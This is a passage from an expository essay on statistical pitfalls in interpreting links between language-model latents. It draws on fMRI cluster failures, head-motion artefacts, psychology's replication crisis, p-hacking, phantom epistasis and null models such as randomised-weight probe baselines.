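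Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, in *Cluster failure* (2016), tested that model on real data. They took scans of people lying at rest, pretended that the people had been doing a task at arbitrary times, and ran 3 million group analyses with three popular software packages. Any "activation" was therefore false, and a working method would have reported activation in only 5 per cent of analyses. With the lenient threshold of 0.01, one common variant of the method found false clusters in 50 per cent or more of analyses. With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still usually above 5 per cent. Tests of single voxels were too cautious. The noise in real brains is correlated over longer distances than the model assumed, and its smoothness varies from place to place.

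Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that the method fails only when the first threshold is low, which was already known and follows from the theory. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues pointed out in a commentary on *Cluster failure* (2017) that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the images. Both replies narrow the claim, but neither validates the studies that used the low threshold.

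The estimated number of affected studies also shrank. The original paper seemed to call all 40,000 published fMRI studies into question, and newspapers repeated the figure. Nichols withdrew it in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, and estimated instead that about 15,000 papers had used cluster methods with a correction, about 3,500 of them with the worst threshold. A further 13,000 had apparently made no correction, which Nichols had not expected. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst threshold. It advised readers to distrust results that only just pass, but said that large clusters with very small p-values might survive a better analysis.

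The same paper responded to critics who thought the pretend tasks unrealistic by testing new designs, including one with different timings for each person. The false-positive rates were essentially the same. It also explained why permutation tests, which shuffle the data and so need no model of the noise, had worked for comparisons between two groups but sometimes failed for a single group. In data from one of the three sites, signals near a large vein happened to follow the pretend task timings in many participants. This artefact cancels out when two groups are compared, but in a single group it looks like a shared response to the task. Shuffling could not remove it because the signal was really in the data, although it did not come from neurons. False positives at that site fell to the expected rate only after the researchers trained a cleaning program on the site's own scans.

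### One dataset, 70 teams

Analysts can reach different answers even with the same dataset and a fixed set of questions. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave the same scans to 70 independent teams and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses, all stated in advance. No two teams chose the same sequence of processing steps, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate brain maps were very similar. The organisers also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet on how many teams would report a significant result. The bettors overestimated this number, including those who had worked with the data themselves.

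The teams could disagree even if each made one reasonable series of choices, reported it honestly, and never searched for the best result. Likewise, if a striking link between two latents comes from a single analysis, another reasonable analysis might not find it, even if the researcher chose the pair beforehand. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers run several analyses of the same data and report all of them.

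### How many people a search needs

Small samples make both false findings and inflated correlations worse. In a commentary on the paper by Vul and colleagues, Yarkoni argued that small samples were the main cause of the inflated correlations. Vul and colleagues confirmed that the largest correlations came from the smallest studies. Correlations of about 0.8 came from studies with an average of 12 participants. They thought the problems caused by small samples and circular analysis made each other worse.

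A correlation of 0.1 between a brain measure and a behaviour would be respectable for a trait with many causes. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at one location chosen in advance, with p below 0.05. If the study searches 10,000 locations and tightens the threshold accordingly, it needs about 2,900. Marek and colleagues (2022), whom *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites on the effects of small samples, found in real data from about 50,000 people that such associations become reproducible only with thousands of participants. Other researchers replied that this applies mainly to tests of one location or connection at a time. A model that combines many weak signals into one prediction can have a larger effect, so it may need fewer participants.

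### False connections from head motion

Functional connectivity is the closest parallel to links between latents. Researchers divide the brain into regions, record the signal in each while a person lies at rest, and correlate the signals over time. Each correlation is an edge in a network. With 300 regions there are 44,850 edges, which creates the familiar problem of multiple tests, but the most damaging errors in this field had a different cause.

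Power and colleagues, in *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012), found that small head movements change correlations throughout the brain, raising many between nearby regions and lowering many between distant ones. This false pattern remained after the standard treatment of realigning the images and subtracting the estimated effect of motion.

Part of the mechanism is that a voxel picks up signal from neighbouring tissue when the head shifts. *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations* notes that movements of less than a millimetre are enough to affect the correlations. Neighbouring regions are likely to be disturbed in similar ways, which makes their signals more alike. A disturbance that two distant regions do not share acts as ordinary noise and lowers their correlation, as in the reliability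 formula above.

A correction for multiple tests cannot remove such an edge, because the correlation is real and only its explanation is wrong. Suppose movement accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in two regional signals, pushes both in the same direction, and is all they have in common, so that their correlation is 0.10. By the formula in the previous section, the largest chance correlation among 44,850 unrelated pairs is about 0.15 with 1,000 independent observations, so the false edge would not stand out. With 10,000 observations, the chance maximum falls to about 0.05, but the false edge stays at 0.10, which is now ten standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. Collecting more data therefore reduces chance findings but makes an artefact look more certain. Splitting the data doesn't help either, because people move their heads in both halves.

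How much motion matters depends on the question. Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012) measured motion in 1,000 healthy young adults and found that most of the variation in people's brain connectivity was unrelated to it. A study that only needs an average map of strong connections may therefore be fairly safe. Comparisons between groups are more vulnerable because children move more than adults, and patients more than healthy volunteers, so a difference in movement can be mistaken for a difference in the brain. According to *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations*, researchers now blame motion for one earlier finding about how connections change as the brain matures.

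*Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude* compared people who had moved more than a millimetre in the scanner with people who had moved less, matching the two groups for diagnosis, and found widespread differences in connectivity. Some were in the same places as the differences it had found between people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. When the analysis included only participants who had moved very little, the differences between patients and volunteers disappeared. This stricter comparison had only nine people in each group, instead of 12 patients and 14 volunteers, so it was also less able to detect a real difference. However, no differences appeared even at a lower threshold.

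Researchers had known since 1996 that motion distorts measurements of activity in single locations. *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016) points out that nobody examined its effect on connections between locations for another 16 years, until three groups reported it almost simultaneously in early 2012. Checking single units does not automatically check the links between them. In a dictionary, for example, a latent may have an accurate label and clean examples, while its link to another latent reflects some third thing that activates both.

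Researchers now often check each edge separately for traces of motion. For example, *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* (2025) calculates the correlation across participants between each edge's strength and how much each person moved, after adjusting for age and sex. It then reports the typical size of this correlation and the share of edges for which it is significant. A good method of estimating connections leaves few edges with significant correlations. The check works only for disturbances that researchers have measured, and it can also flag a genuine edge if restless people really have different connections.

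### From an active region to a mental process

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound measurement. They often see activity in a region, recall that earlier studies linked the region to fear, and conclude that the participants were afraid. Poldrack (2006) called attention to the weakness of this step, known as reverse inference. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* explains that the same region may already be linked to various psychological functions.

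Bayes' rule makes the problem exact:

$$P(\mathrm{fear} \mid \mathrm{active}) = \frac{P(\mathrm{active} \mid \mathrm{fear})\,P(\mathrm{fear})}{P(\mathrm{active})}$$

Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve fear and 40 per cent of tasks that do not, and a fifth of all tasks involve fear. When the region is active, the probability that the task involves fear is $0.16/(0.16 + 0.32)$, or one third. The earlier studies established the 80 per cent, which is the probability that the region is active when the task involves fear.

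Concluding that a concept is present because a latent is active is the same kind of inference, and a striking link between two latents requires it twice. If each latent's label correctly describes 70 per cent of its activations, and the errors are independent, both labels are right only about half of the time that the two latents are active together. Errors may be even more common in these cases, because a text that unexpectedly activates two unrelated latents is unusual, and labels tend to describe typical texts.

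### What carries over to networks

Selection inflates results for latents just as it does for voxels. Someone who picks the pairs with the highest NPMI and reports their NPMI in the same documents exaggerates it. The problem with the odd and even scanning runs can also arise when splitting a collection of documents, so every choice that depends on the data, including which latents to keep and where to set the threshold, has to be made using only the discovery set.

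Document length is one counterpart to head motion, because a long document gives every latent more chances to activate. In a hypothetical collection, half the documents are short and half are long, and two unrelated latents are each active in 1 per cent of the short ones and 10 per cent of the long ones. The latents occur together about 1.7 times as often as expected under independence. Phi is only 0.04, but with 100,000 documents that is 12 standard errors from zero. Unlike head motion, document length is easy to measure exactly, and researchers can compare documents of equal length. Repeated boilerplate and the source of a text can have the same effect, but are harder to list in full.

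In other respects, networks are much easier to study. Researchers can read activations directly, without a scanner, and text costs less than participants, so they can avoid the small samples of early brain imaging. Eklund and colleagues had to use resting people to stand in for brains doing nothing relevant, but a researcher studying a network can construct the comparison directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several comparisons that take little compute, each of which rules out a different explanation: randomising all the weights, resetting only one block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

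The largest advantage interpretability researchers have is that they can intervene. Brain researchers could rarely switch off one region in a healthy person to see whether a connection mattered, so they argued for years about correlations. An interpretability researcher can change a latent's activation while keeping the text the same, so document length cannot explain the result. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that redundant pathways hide a component's effect and also allow incompatible explanations to pass the same causal test.

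Scanning a person again gives new information because the noise differs each time, but running the same network on the same prompt again gives practically the same activations, so reruns add nothing. The uncertainty comes from the choice of texts, the choice of model, and the dictionary, which would come out differently with another random seed. However many documents it uses, a study of one network has a sample of one for any claim about language models in general, whereas a brain study with 1,000 participants can support a claim about people in general.

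## What the replication movement learned about surprising results

Around 2010, many psychologists began to doubt results published in their own journals, including some famous for being surprising. Over the next 15 years, researchers repeated hundreds of studies with new data to see which findings would recur. Most of the original studies tested a few hypotheses rather than billions of pairs, so the replications show how often findings fail even without a huge search.

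### Why surprise counts against a finding

A result is surprising if people thought beforehand that it was unlikely. If their expectations are at all accurate, surprising hypotheses are true less often than ordinary ones, so chance produces a larger share of the positive results among them. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, expressed this as a formula. Let $R$ be the number of real relationships among those tested, divided by the number that do not exist. Let $\alpha$ be the threshold for the p-value and $1-\beta$ the power, which is the chance of detecting a relationship that is real. The share of positive findings that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is

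$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

Suppose that 1 candidate link in 10,000 is real, and that the test has a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.001. Among a million candidates, 100 are real, and the test detects 80 of them. About 1,000 of the others pass by chance, so only about 7 per cent of the positives are real. If 1 candidate in 10 were real, about 99 per cent of the positives from the same test would be real.

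Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out a simpler version, in which the odds after a positive result are the odds before the study multiplied by power divided by threshold. In this example, a positive result multiplies the odds by 800 whether or not the link is surprising, but a surprising link starts from much lower odds. To raise the PPV in the example to 50 per cent, the researcher would need a threshold of 0.00008, and for 95 per cent, about 0.000004.

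Testing the candidates again is often easier. If the researcher tests the 1,080 positives on new data with a threshold of 0.05 and the same power, 64 real links and about 50 false ones pass, so the PPV rises to 56 per cent. With a threshold of 0.001 in the second test, it rises to 98 per cent. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes the general case for retesting and cites a survey from genetics, where researchers also search many candidates. Of 166 reported associations between gene variants and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

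The calculation so far assumes that chance is the only source of false findings. Ioannidis also allowed for bias, $u$, which is the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive anyway because of how they designed, analysed or reported the study:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R + u\beta R}{(1-\beta)R + u\beta R + \alpha + u(1-\alpha)}$$

If $u$ is only 1 per cent, the PPV in the example falls from 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent, because bias adds about 10,000 false links to the results of the search of a million candidates. Like the false connections from head motion, these links would survive a stricter threshold and a second test with the same bias.

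The title of Ioannidis's paper is more controversial than the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called the argument partly circular because the model lets no study provide more than modest evidence. The formula uses only whether a result passed the threshold, so a link with a p-value of $10^{-12}$ counts no more than one that barely passed. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) notes that other critics found the assumptions too pessimistic. Its title refers to another problem, that the model treats every hypothesis as simply true or false. A great many pairs of latents are associated at least slightly because texts have topics, so $R$ depends on how strong a link must be to count as real. The formula is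 therefore better for comparing surprising links with ordinary ones than for estimating how many published links are false.

### Repeating published studies

The Open Science Collaboration ran the best-known test of these ideas, reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. By default, they repeated the last experiment in each article and chose one key result before collecting any data. They used the original materials where possible, asked the original researchers to review the design, and publicly registered their plans.

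Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a significant result, but only 36 per cent of the replications found one. Given their size, about 89 replications should have succeeded if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

The project also rated how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects replicated less often, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.24 between surprise and a significant replication. On its own, this correlation would have a p-value of about 0.016, but it is one of 65 in the same table, which compares 13 study characteristics with five measures of replication success. More surprising effects tended to do worse on all five measures, but the measures overlap, so they are not independent confirmations.

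The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better. Of the original findings with p below 0.001, 20 of 32 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 with p above 0.04. In cognitive psychology, 50 per cent of effects replicated, compared with 25 per cent in social psychology. Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect*, attributed this difference partly to social psychologists testing hypotheses that were less likely to be true, which corresponds to a lower $R$ in the formula. However, Replication Index's *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* objects that their method of estimating false positives from replications that came out in the opposite direction relies on a false assumption.

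The largest recent project, Tyner and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found similar results. It tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples can't explain this, since the typical replication had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Part of the fall is expected because the project repeated only positive results, and selecting for positive results tends to inflate the original correlations.

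The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across 13 definitions. The most generous definition combined the new and original data, so any exaggeration in the original counted towards success. Pooling the discovery and confirmation sets would be the equivalent mistake when testing a link between latents.

The project was part of a programme called SCORE, which also examined what happens when someone reanalyses the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers in their own way. They reached the original conclusion in 74 per cent of cases, but obtained nearly the same effect size in only 34 per cent. As with the 70 brain imaging teams, the analysts' honest choices of method were enough to change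 the result.

Even repeating the original analysis exactly was often impossible. Only 24 per cent of 600 papers had data available. Other researchers precisely reproduced 77 per cent of the results when they had both the data and the code, but only 11 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

### Forecasting which findings will fail

If surprise is evidence against a finding, people's doubts should predict which findings fail to replicate. Researchers have tested this with surveys and with prediction markets, where the price of a bet that a finding will replicate serves as the traders' joint estimate of that probability.

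Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined prediction-market and survey forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects. The markets classified 73 per cent correctly and the surveys 66 per cent. Giving the same answer for every finding would have been right about half the time. The forecasters were too optimistic, though. The average market price implied that 63 per cent of the findings would replicate, but only 49 per cent did.

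Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used traders' forecasts to choose which experiments to repeat. The 162 traders bet on whether 41 online experiments from one prominent journal would replicate, knowing that the researchers would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. A low forecast is therefore a reason to ask for stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that a finding is false.

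SCORE produced similar results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that, on 37 replications, markets were typically 73 per cent accurate and structured group discussion was typically 68 per cent accurate.

These results don't isolate the effect of surprise, because the forecasters could also see the original studies. Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-values were also related to replication outcomes, so a forecaster could do fairly well by distrusting weak evidence. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* asked researchers about 22 hypotheses in new experiments, and neither the market nor the survey predicted the results well. That study had only 39 traders, but it suggests that judging whether an idea is plausible is harder than judging a published result.

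Automated forecasts are less dependable. Three systems built for SCORE, described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, could not distinguish replicable claims from the rest. The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in three rounds. No team beat a forecast of 50 per cent for every claim in the first round, all 15 teams beat it in the second, and only 8 of 15 beat it in the third. Even then, 61 per cent of the claims with the highest scores replicated, compared with 29 per cent of those with the lowest. A model's judgement that a link is implausible may thus be informative, but its accuracy can vary between sets of claims.

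### Flexible analysis

Low prior odds explain only some of the failures. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how much ordinary freedom in the analysis increases false positives. For each scenario, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and let the researcher report any version of the analysis that reached p below 0.05. In one of their examples, quoted in *Questionable research practices*, a researcher measures both how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it, and can test either measure or a combination.

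| What the researcher could choose | False positives at p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group after testing the first 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Even at the stricter threshold of 0.01, the four choices together produced 21.5 per cent false positives, more than 20 times the nominal rate.

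To show that this works with real people, Simmons and colleagues had students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the students' fathers' ages, they found that listening to the Beatles song made students about a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). Their first description of the study was accurate but left out a third song, many other measurements and repeated checks of the results during data collection.

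The 60.7 per cent figure applies only to studies of effects that do not exist, and only if the researcher uses all four kinds of freedom. How many published results are false also depends on $R$ and on how often researchers do this. The figure therefore does not establish that most published results could be false, although Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) says the paper shook psychology by suggesting so.

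*Psychology's Renaissance*, a later review by Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), argued that this practice, known as p-hacking, had also hidden the need for larger samples. Small studies should often have missed even real effects, but flexible analysis let researchers keep getting significant results anyway.

Gelman and Loken (2013) pointed out in *The garden of forking paths* that a single analysis can cause the same problem as p-hacking, a term that suggests trying many analyses and keeping the best. This can happen when the details of the analysis depend on the data, even if the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance and never ran a second test.

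Suppose a researcher expects two latents to be linked and looks through the texts in which they are active. The overlap seems clearest in legal documents, so the researcher runs one test there and gets p = 0.03. If the overlap had seemed clearest in medical documents, the researcher would have tested it there instead. With ten independent types of document and no real link, the type with the clearest overlap will have p below 0.05 about 40 per cent of the time. The researcher should therefore correct the p-value for all ten possible tests, even though only one was run. A log of every analysis would list only that one test, so readers could not detect the problem from it.

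### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data. In principle this solves Gelman and Loken's problem, because the analysis can no longer depend on the results. Holzmeister and colleagues describe the evidence for its benefits as still limited, citing some recent studies in its favour and others that raise problems.

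Preregistrations can be vague. Bakker and colleagues (2020) compared preregistrations written freely with ones that followed a detailed template. The ones that followed the template left researchers fewer choices to exploit, but neither format removed all of them. Researchers also don't always follow their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023) compared preregistrations with the resulting papers and found that about half the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, and more than half added at least one that wasn't in the plan.

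This may be why preregistration alone has had less effect than its supporters hoped. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

Registered reports go further by having a journal review the plan and agree to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so neither the researchers nor the editors gain from a positive result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. The 96 per cent is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a power of about 0.96 to achieve it,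 far more than most psychology studies have.

The gap is not an exact measure of the format's effect, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. More than half of the registered reports were replications, but this explains little of the gap, because only half of the reports that tested new ideas supported their first hypothesis.

Larger samples also help, by raising a study's power. In the formula, raising the power from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the odds that a positive finding is true by four, but raising it from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 multiplies them by only another 1.25. Beyond 0.8, more data help by letting the researcher use a much stricter threshold without missing real effects. They also improve the estimate of an effect's size. Holzmeister and colleagues, whose replications were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals, found that even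 effects that replicated were only about 70 per cent of their original size.

Multi-site replication repeats the same study in many laboratories. In Many Labs 2, which Gordon and colleagues include in their analysis, 14 of 28 findings replicated under a strict threshold of p below 0.0001. The project also tested a common defence of failed replications, that the effect exists but depends on the people or the setting. Differences between sites explained less of the variation in results than differences between the effects themselves. A claim about language models in general can be tested similarly by repeating the study on other models.

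The paper with the most prominent evidence that these remedies work in combination was retracted. Neuroscience News' *Best Practices Boost Replicability in Social Behavior Studies* describes the six-year project, which had about 120,000 participants. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and repeated one another's studies, using preregistration and large samples. On average, the replications found effects 97 per cent as large as the originals, compared with about half in earlier projects.

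*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, although the paper stated that they had, and they had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data. The remedies may still work, but this project is no longer evidence that they do.

The results for newer papers are not yet encouraging. The papers in SCORE date from before many of the reforms took hold, so their replication rate is weak evidence about current practice. The Center for Open Science has since run a project on health behaviour that, according to its 2025 announcement, covers studies published between 2015 and 2024. Of the 41 claims with completed replications in the forecasting contest, 46 per cent replicated. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to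 60 per cent, and the field is different, so we can't tell from this figure whether there has been a modest improvement.

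## Choosing what a link is compared with

A link that replicates is unlikely to be due to chance, but "chance" can mean several things. Two latents might occur together five times as often as they would if they were independent, yet exactly as often as expected from the mix of documents in the collection. A researcher therefore has to choose a null that fits the claim. The table lists seven nulls from weakest to strongest, but the order is only approximate because the first three mainly test claims about the texts and the others mainly test claims about the model or its labels.

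| Null | Question it answers | What could still explain a link that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Do the latents occur together more often than their frequencies predict? | Topics, document length, special tokens |
| Shuffling within document source | Do they occur together more often than the mix of sources predicts? | Anything that varies within a source |
| Matched random pairs | Is the link stronger than usual for latents this common and this active? | A cause that affects this pair but not most others |
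| Random directions | Are the two directions closer than directions drawn at random? | By-products of fitting many features into few dimensions |
| Shuffled labels | Does the result depend on which label goes with which latent or text? | Information already present in the words |
| Randomised weights | Does the result depend on anything the model learned? | Simple regularities that any trained model picks up |
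| Partly trained checkpoint | Did the link appear along with the ability it is supposed to explain? | Other changes at the same stage of training |

### Nulls for co-activation

Clarke and colleagues used independence as their null and ran into one of its weaknesses in Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model. Each text given to the model starts with a special token, and activity on that token created strong links between latents. They excluded all special tokens from their counts for Gemma. GPT-2 Small did not have this problem because the people who trained its dictionaries had already removed the token.

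A single token per text can make two unrelated latents look strongly linked. Suppose every text is 1,000 tokens long, and each latent is active on the start token and, independently, on 1 in 1,000 of the other tokens. The latents are then active together about 250 times as often as independence predicts, and phi is 0.5, compared with zero when the start token is excluded.

Clarke and colleagues also found that pairs occurring together more often than independence predicts were less common in larger dictionaries. Some links therefore depend on how finely the dictionary divides concepts, and a link that appears at only one dictionary size is weak evidence about the model.

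Shuffling within document source is a stricter null. The researcher randomly reassigns each latent's activations among documents from the same source, such as court rulings or forum posts. The expected number of shared documents is then

$$E_{ij} = \sum_g n_g\, p_{ig}\, p_{jg}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of documents from source $g$, and $p_{ig}$ is the share of them in which latent $i$ is active. Consider a hypothetical collection of 1,000 court rulings and 9,000 forum posts, with two latents that are each active in 20 per cent of the rulings and 1 per cent of the posts. Independence predicts about 8 shared documents, while shuffling within source predicts about 41. If the latents actually share 41 documents, the link looks five times stronger than chance under the first null and disappears under the second.

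The same method works for document length, language or date. Finer groups remove more confounds but leave less to shuffle, and if every group contains a single document, shuffling changes nothing. The right grouping also depends on the claim. Differences between sources are a confound if the claim is that the model connects two concepts, but they are part of the finding if the claim is that the concepts occur together in the collection as a whole.

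Researchers can't list every confound, but they can compare the pair with other pairs that have the same confounds. If long documents raise the co-activation of most pairs, they raise it for matched random pairs too. Matching on frequency is essential, because rare latents reach a high NPMI by chance far more often than common ones. If the controls were common latents, a chance association between rare ones would look highly unusual.

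Matching on strength matters most for interventions, because switching off a strongly active latent tends to change more downstream, whatever it represents. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Parsons and colleagues that tested whether boosting two related latents together had a different effect from boosting two random ones.

Some control pairs will have real links, which makes the comparison slightly too strict. The more serious weakness is that the controls share only general confounds with the pair under test, so the comparison cannot rule out a hidden cause that affects that pair alone.

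### A confound that replicates

Geneticists encountered such a hidden cause when they searched for epistasis, in which the effect of one DNA variant depends on another. In 2014, Hemani and colleagues reported 501 such interactions, based on blood samples from 846 people. Each pair of variants seemed to jointly influence how active a gene was, with a p-value below $3 \times 10^{-16}$, which was too small to be explained by the number of tests. They also checked the interactions in two independent datasets, where 30 passed a strict threshold.

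Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, retested the interactions in 450 people with whole-genome data. Many replicated strongly, but in each case a single third variant could explain the entire effect.

The original study had measured only some variants and used them as markers for their neighbours, because people tend to inherit nearby variants together. Suppose a hidden variant makes a gene more active and occurs on every chromosome that carries both marker A and marker B, and on no others. A statistical test will find an interaction between A and B, even though neither marker affects the gene. The same will happen in any new sample with the same pattern of inheritance, so replication cannot reveal the mistake.

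Hemani and colleagues replied that this could not explain interactions in which one of the variants was far from the gene. They investigated those cases for several years, then retracted the paper. In *Retraction Note*, Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) explain that their test can produce too many false positives when a marker only partly captures a nearby variant with a large effect. They could no longer tell whether the interactions reflected biology or this flaw in the test.

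All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, but one, Greg Gibson, opposed the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), Gibson argued that retracting the paper would discourage scientists from correcting their own work. The senior author, Joseph Powell, said the test was widely used and had a deep theoretical basis. He said that finding its flaw took simulations with hundreds of billions of tests.

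de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, measured how often hidden variants create false interactions. They took real human genotypes, simulated a trait with one causal variant and no interactions, and tested pairs of markers with a threshold of 0.05. With 250,000 people and a causal variant that explained 1 per cent of the variation in the trait, as many as 28 per cent of tests found an interaction. The problem grew with sample size, as it did for head motion in brain imaging. It was also worst for markers that were only weakly correlated with each other, so some researchers' practice of testing only such pairs did not prevent it.

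The simulations showed no excess of false interactions between markers on different chromosomes, which seems to conflict with the retraction. This may be because the simulated variants had small effects, while the problem described in the retraction involves large ones.

A second team reached a similar conclusion about variants close to the genes they regulate. *Are Genetic Interactions Influencing Gene Expression Evidence for Biological Epistasis*, an early version of the study, reports that 363 of the 803 interactions the team could retest replicated. In the published version, *Are Interactions between cis-Regulatory Variants Evidence for Biological Epistasis or Statistical Artifacts?*, Fish, Capra and Bush (2016) found that every interaction had at least one known confounder that could explain it, and that replication did not protect against some of these confounders.

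Some interactions survive this kind of check. In *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, Brown, Buil and colleagues (2014) reported 131 replicated interactions, 57 of which remained significant after they adjusted for the effects of single variants. But *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* describes the problem as unsolved. The best available protection is to adjust for every known single-variant effect, and even this may not be enough.

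In a language model, a third latent can play the role of the hidden variant. Latents for vaccines and for house prices might occur together only because both are active on the navigation menu of one news site. To test this, a researcher can recompute the link separately for documents where a "navigation menu" latent is active and documents where it isn't. If the link vanishes in both groups, the menu probably explains it. With a full dictionary, the researcher can repeat the test with every other latent.

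This check can remove a real link if the third latent is an intermediate step between the other two, or a near-copy of one of them. It also can't detect a cause that the dictionary doesn't capture.

### Nulls for claims about the model

A claim that a model associates two concepts needs a null that changes something about the model while keeping the texts the same.

The simplest comparison for cosine similarity is with random directions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. By the same reasoning as for chance correlations, the largest cosine among $M$ pairs is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln M/d}$. This is about 0.1 across all pairs of 65,536 latents in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.35 across all pairs of 4,096 latents in a model with 256 dimensions. Real activations vary much more along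 some dimensions than others, so even unrelated latents may have higher cosines than this. A fairer null draws random directions with the same uneven variance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a related null, which applies one random rotation to all the activations at a layer. This can test a virtual weight between two layers, because rotating the earlier latent's direction but not the later one's removes any special alignment between them. It can't test the cosine between two latents in the same dictionary, because rotating both leaves the angle between them unchanged.

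Shuffling labels helps test claims about a group of links. For example, to test whether latents for offensive language have unusually strong links to latents for religion, a researcher can randomly reassign the labels among equally common latents and repeat the comparison many times. This shows whether the pattern depends on the labels, but not whether the model had to learn it.

Experiments with probes show why this matters. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of a text from a model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on a trained network with probes on $B$ copies of the network whose weights are random. If $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ the accuracy on random copy $b$, the p-value is

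$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network. The number of copies limits how small the p-value can get, which is covered in the next section.

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random copies of BERT. The probes had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At every layer of the trained model, they did far better than chance, which is about how well they would do with shuffled labels. But they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers.

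The test detected nothing that training had added, but BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A random network also turns each word into its own distinctive pattern, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. Comparing the trained model with random guessing would have credited the model with information already in the words.

When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open model. The researchers randomised the later parts of the network but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers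 reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was highly significant by the end of the network. So the model builds up some knowledge of geography in its later layers, but much of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

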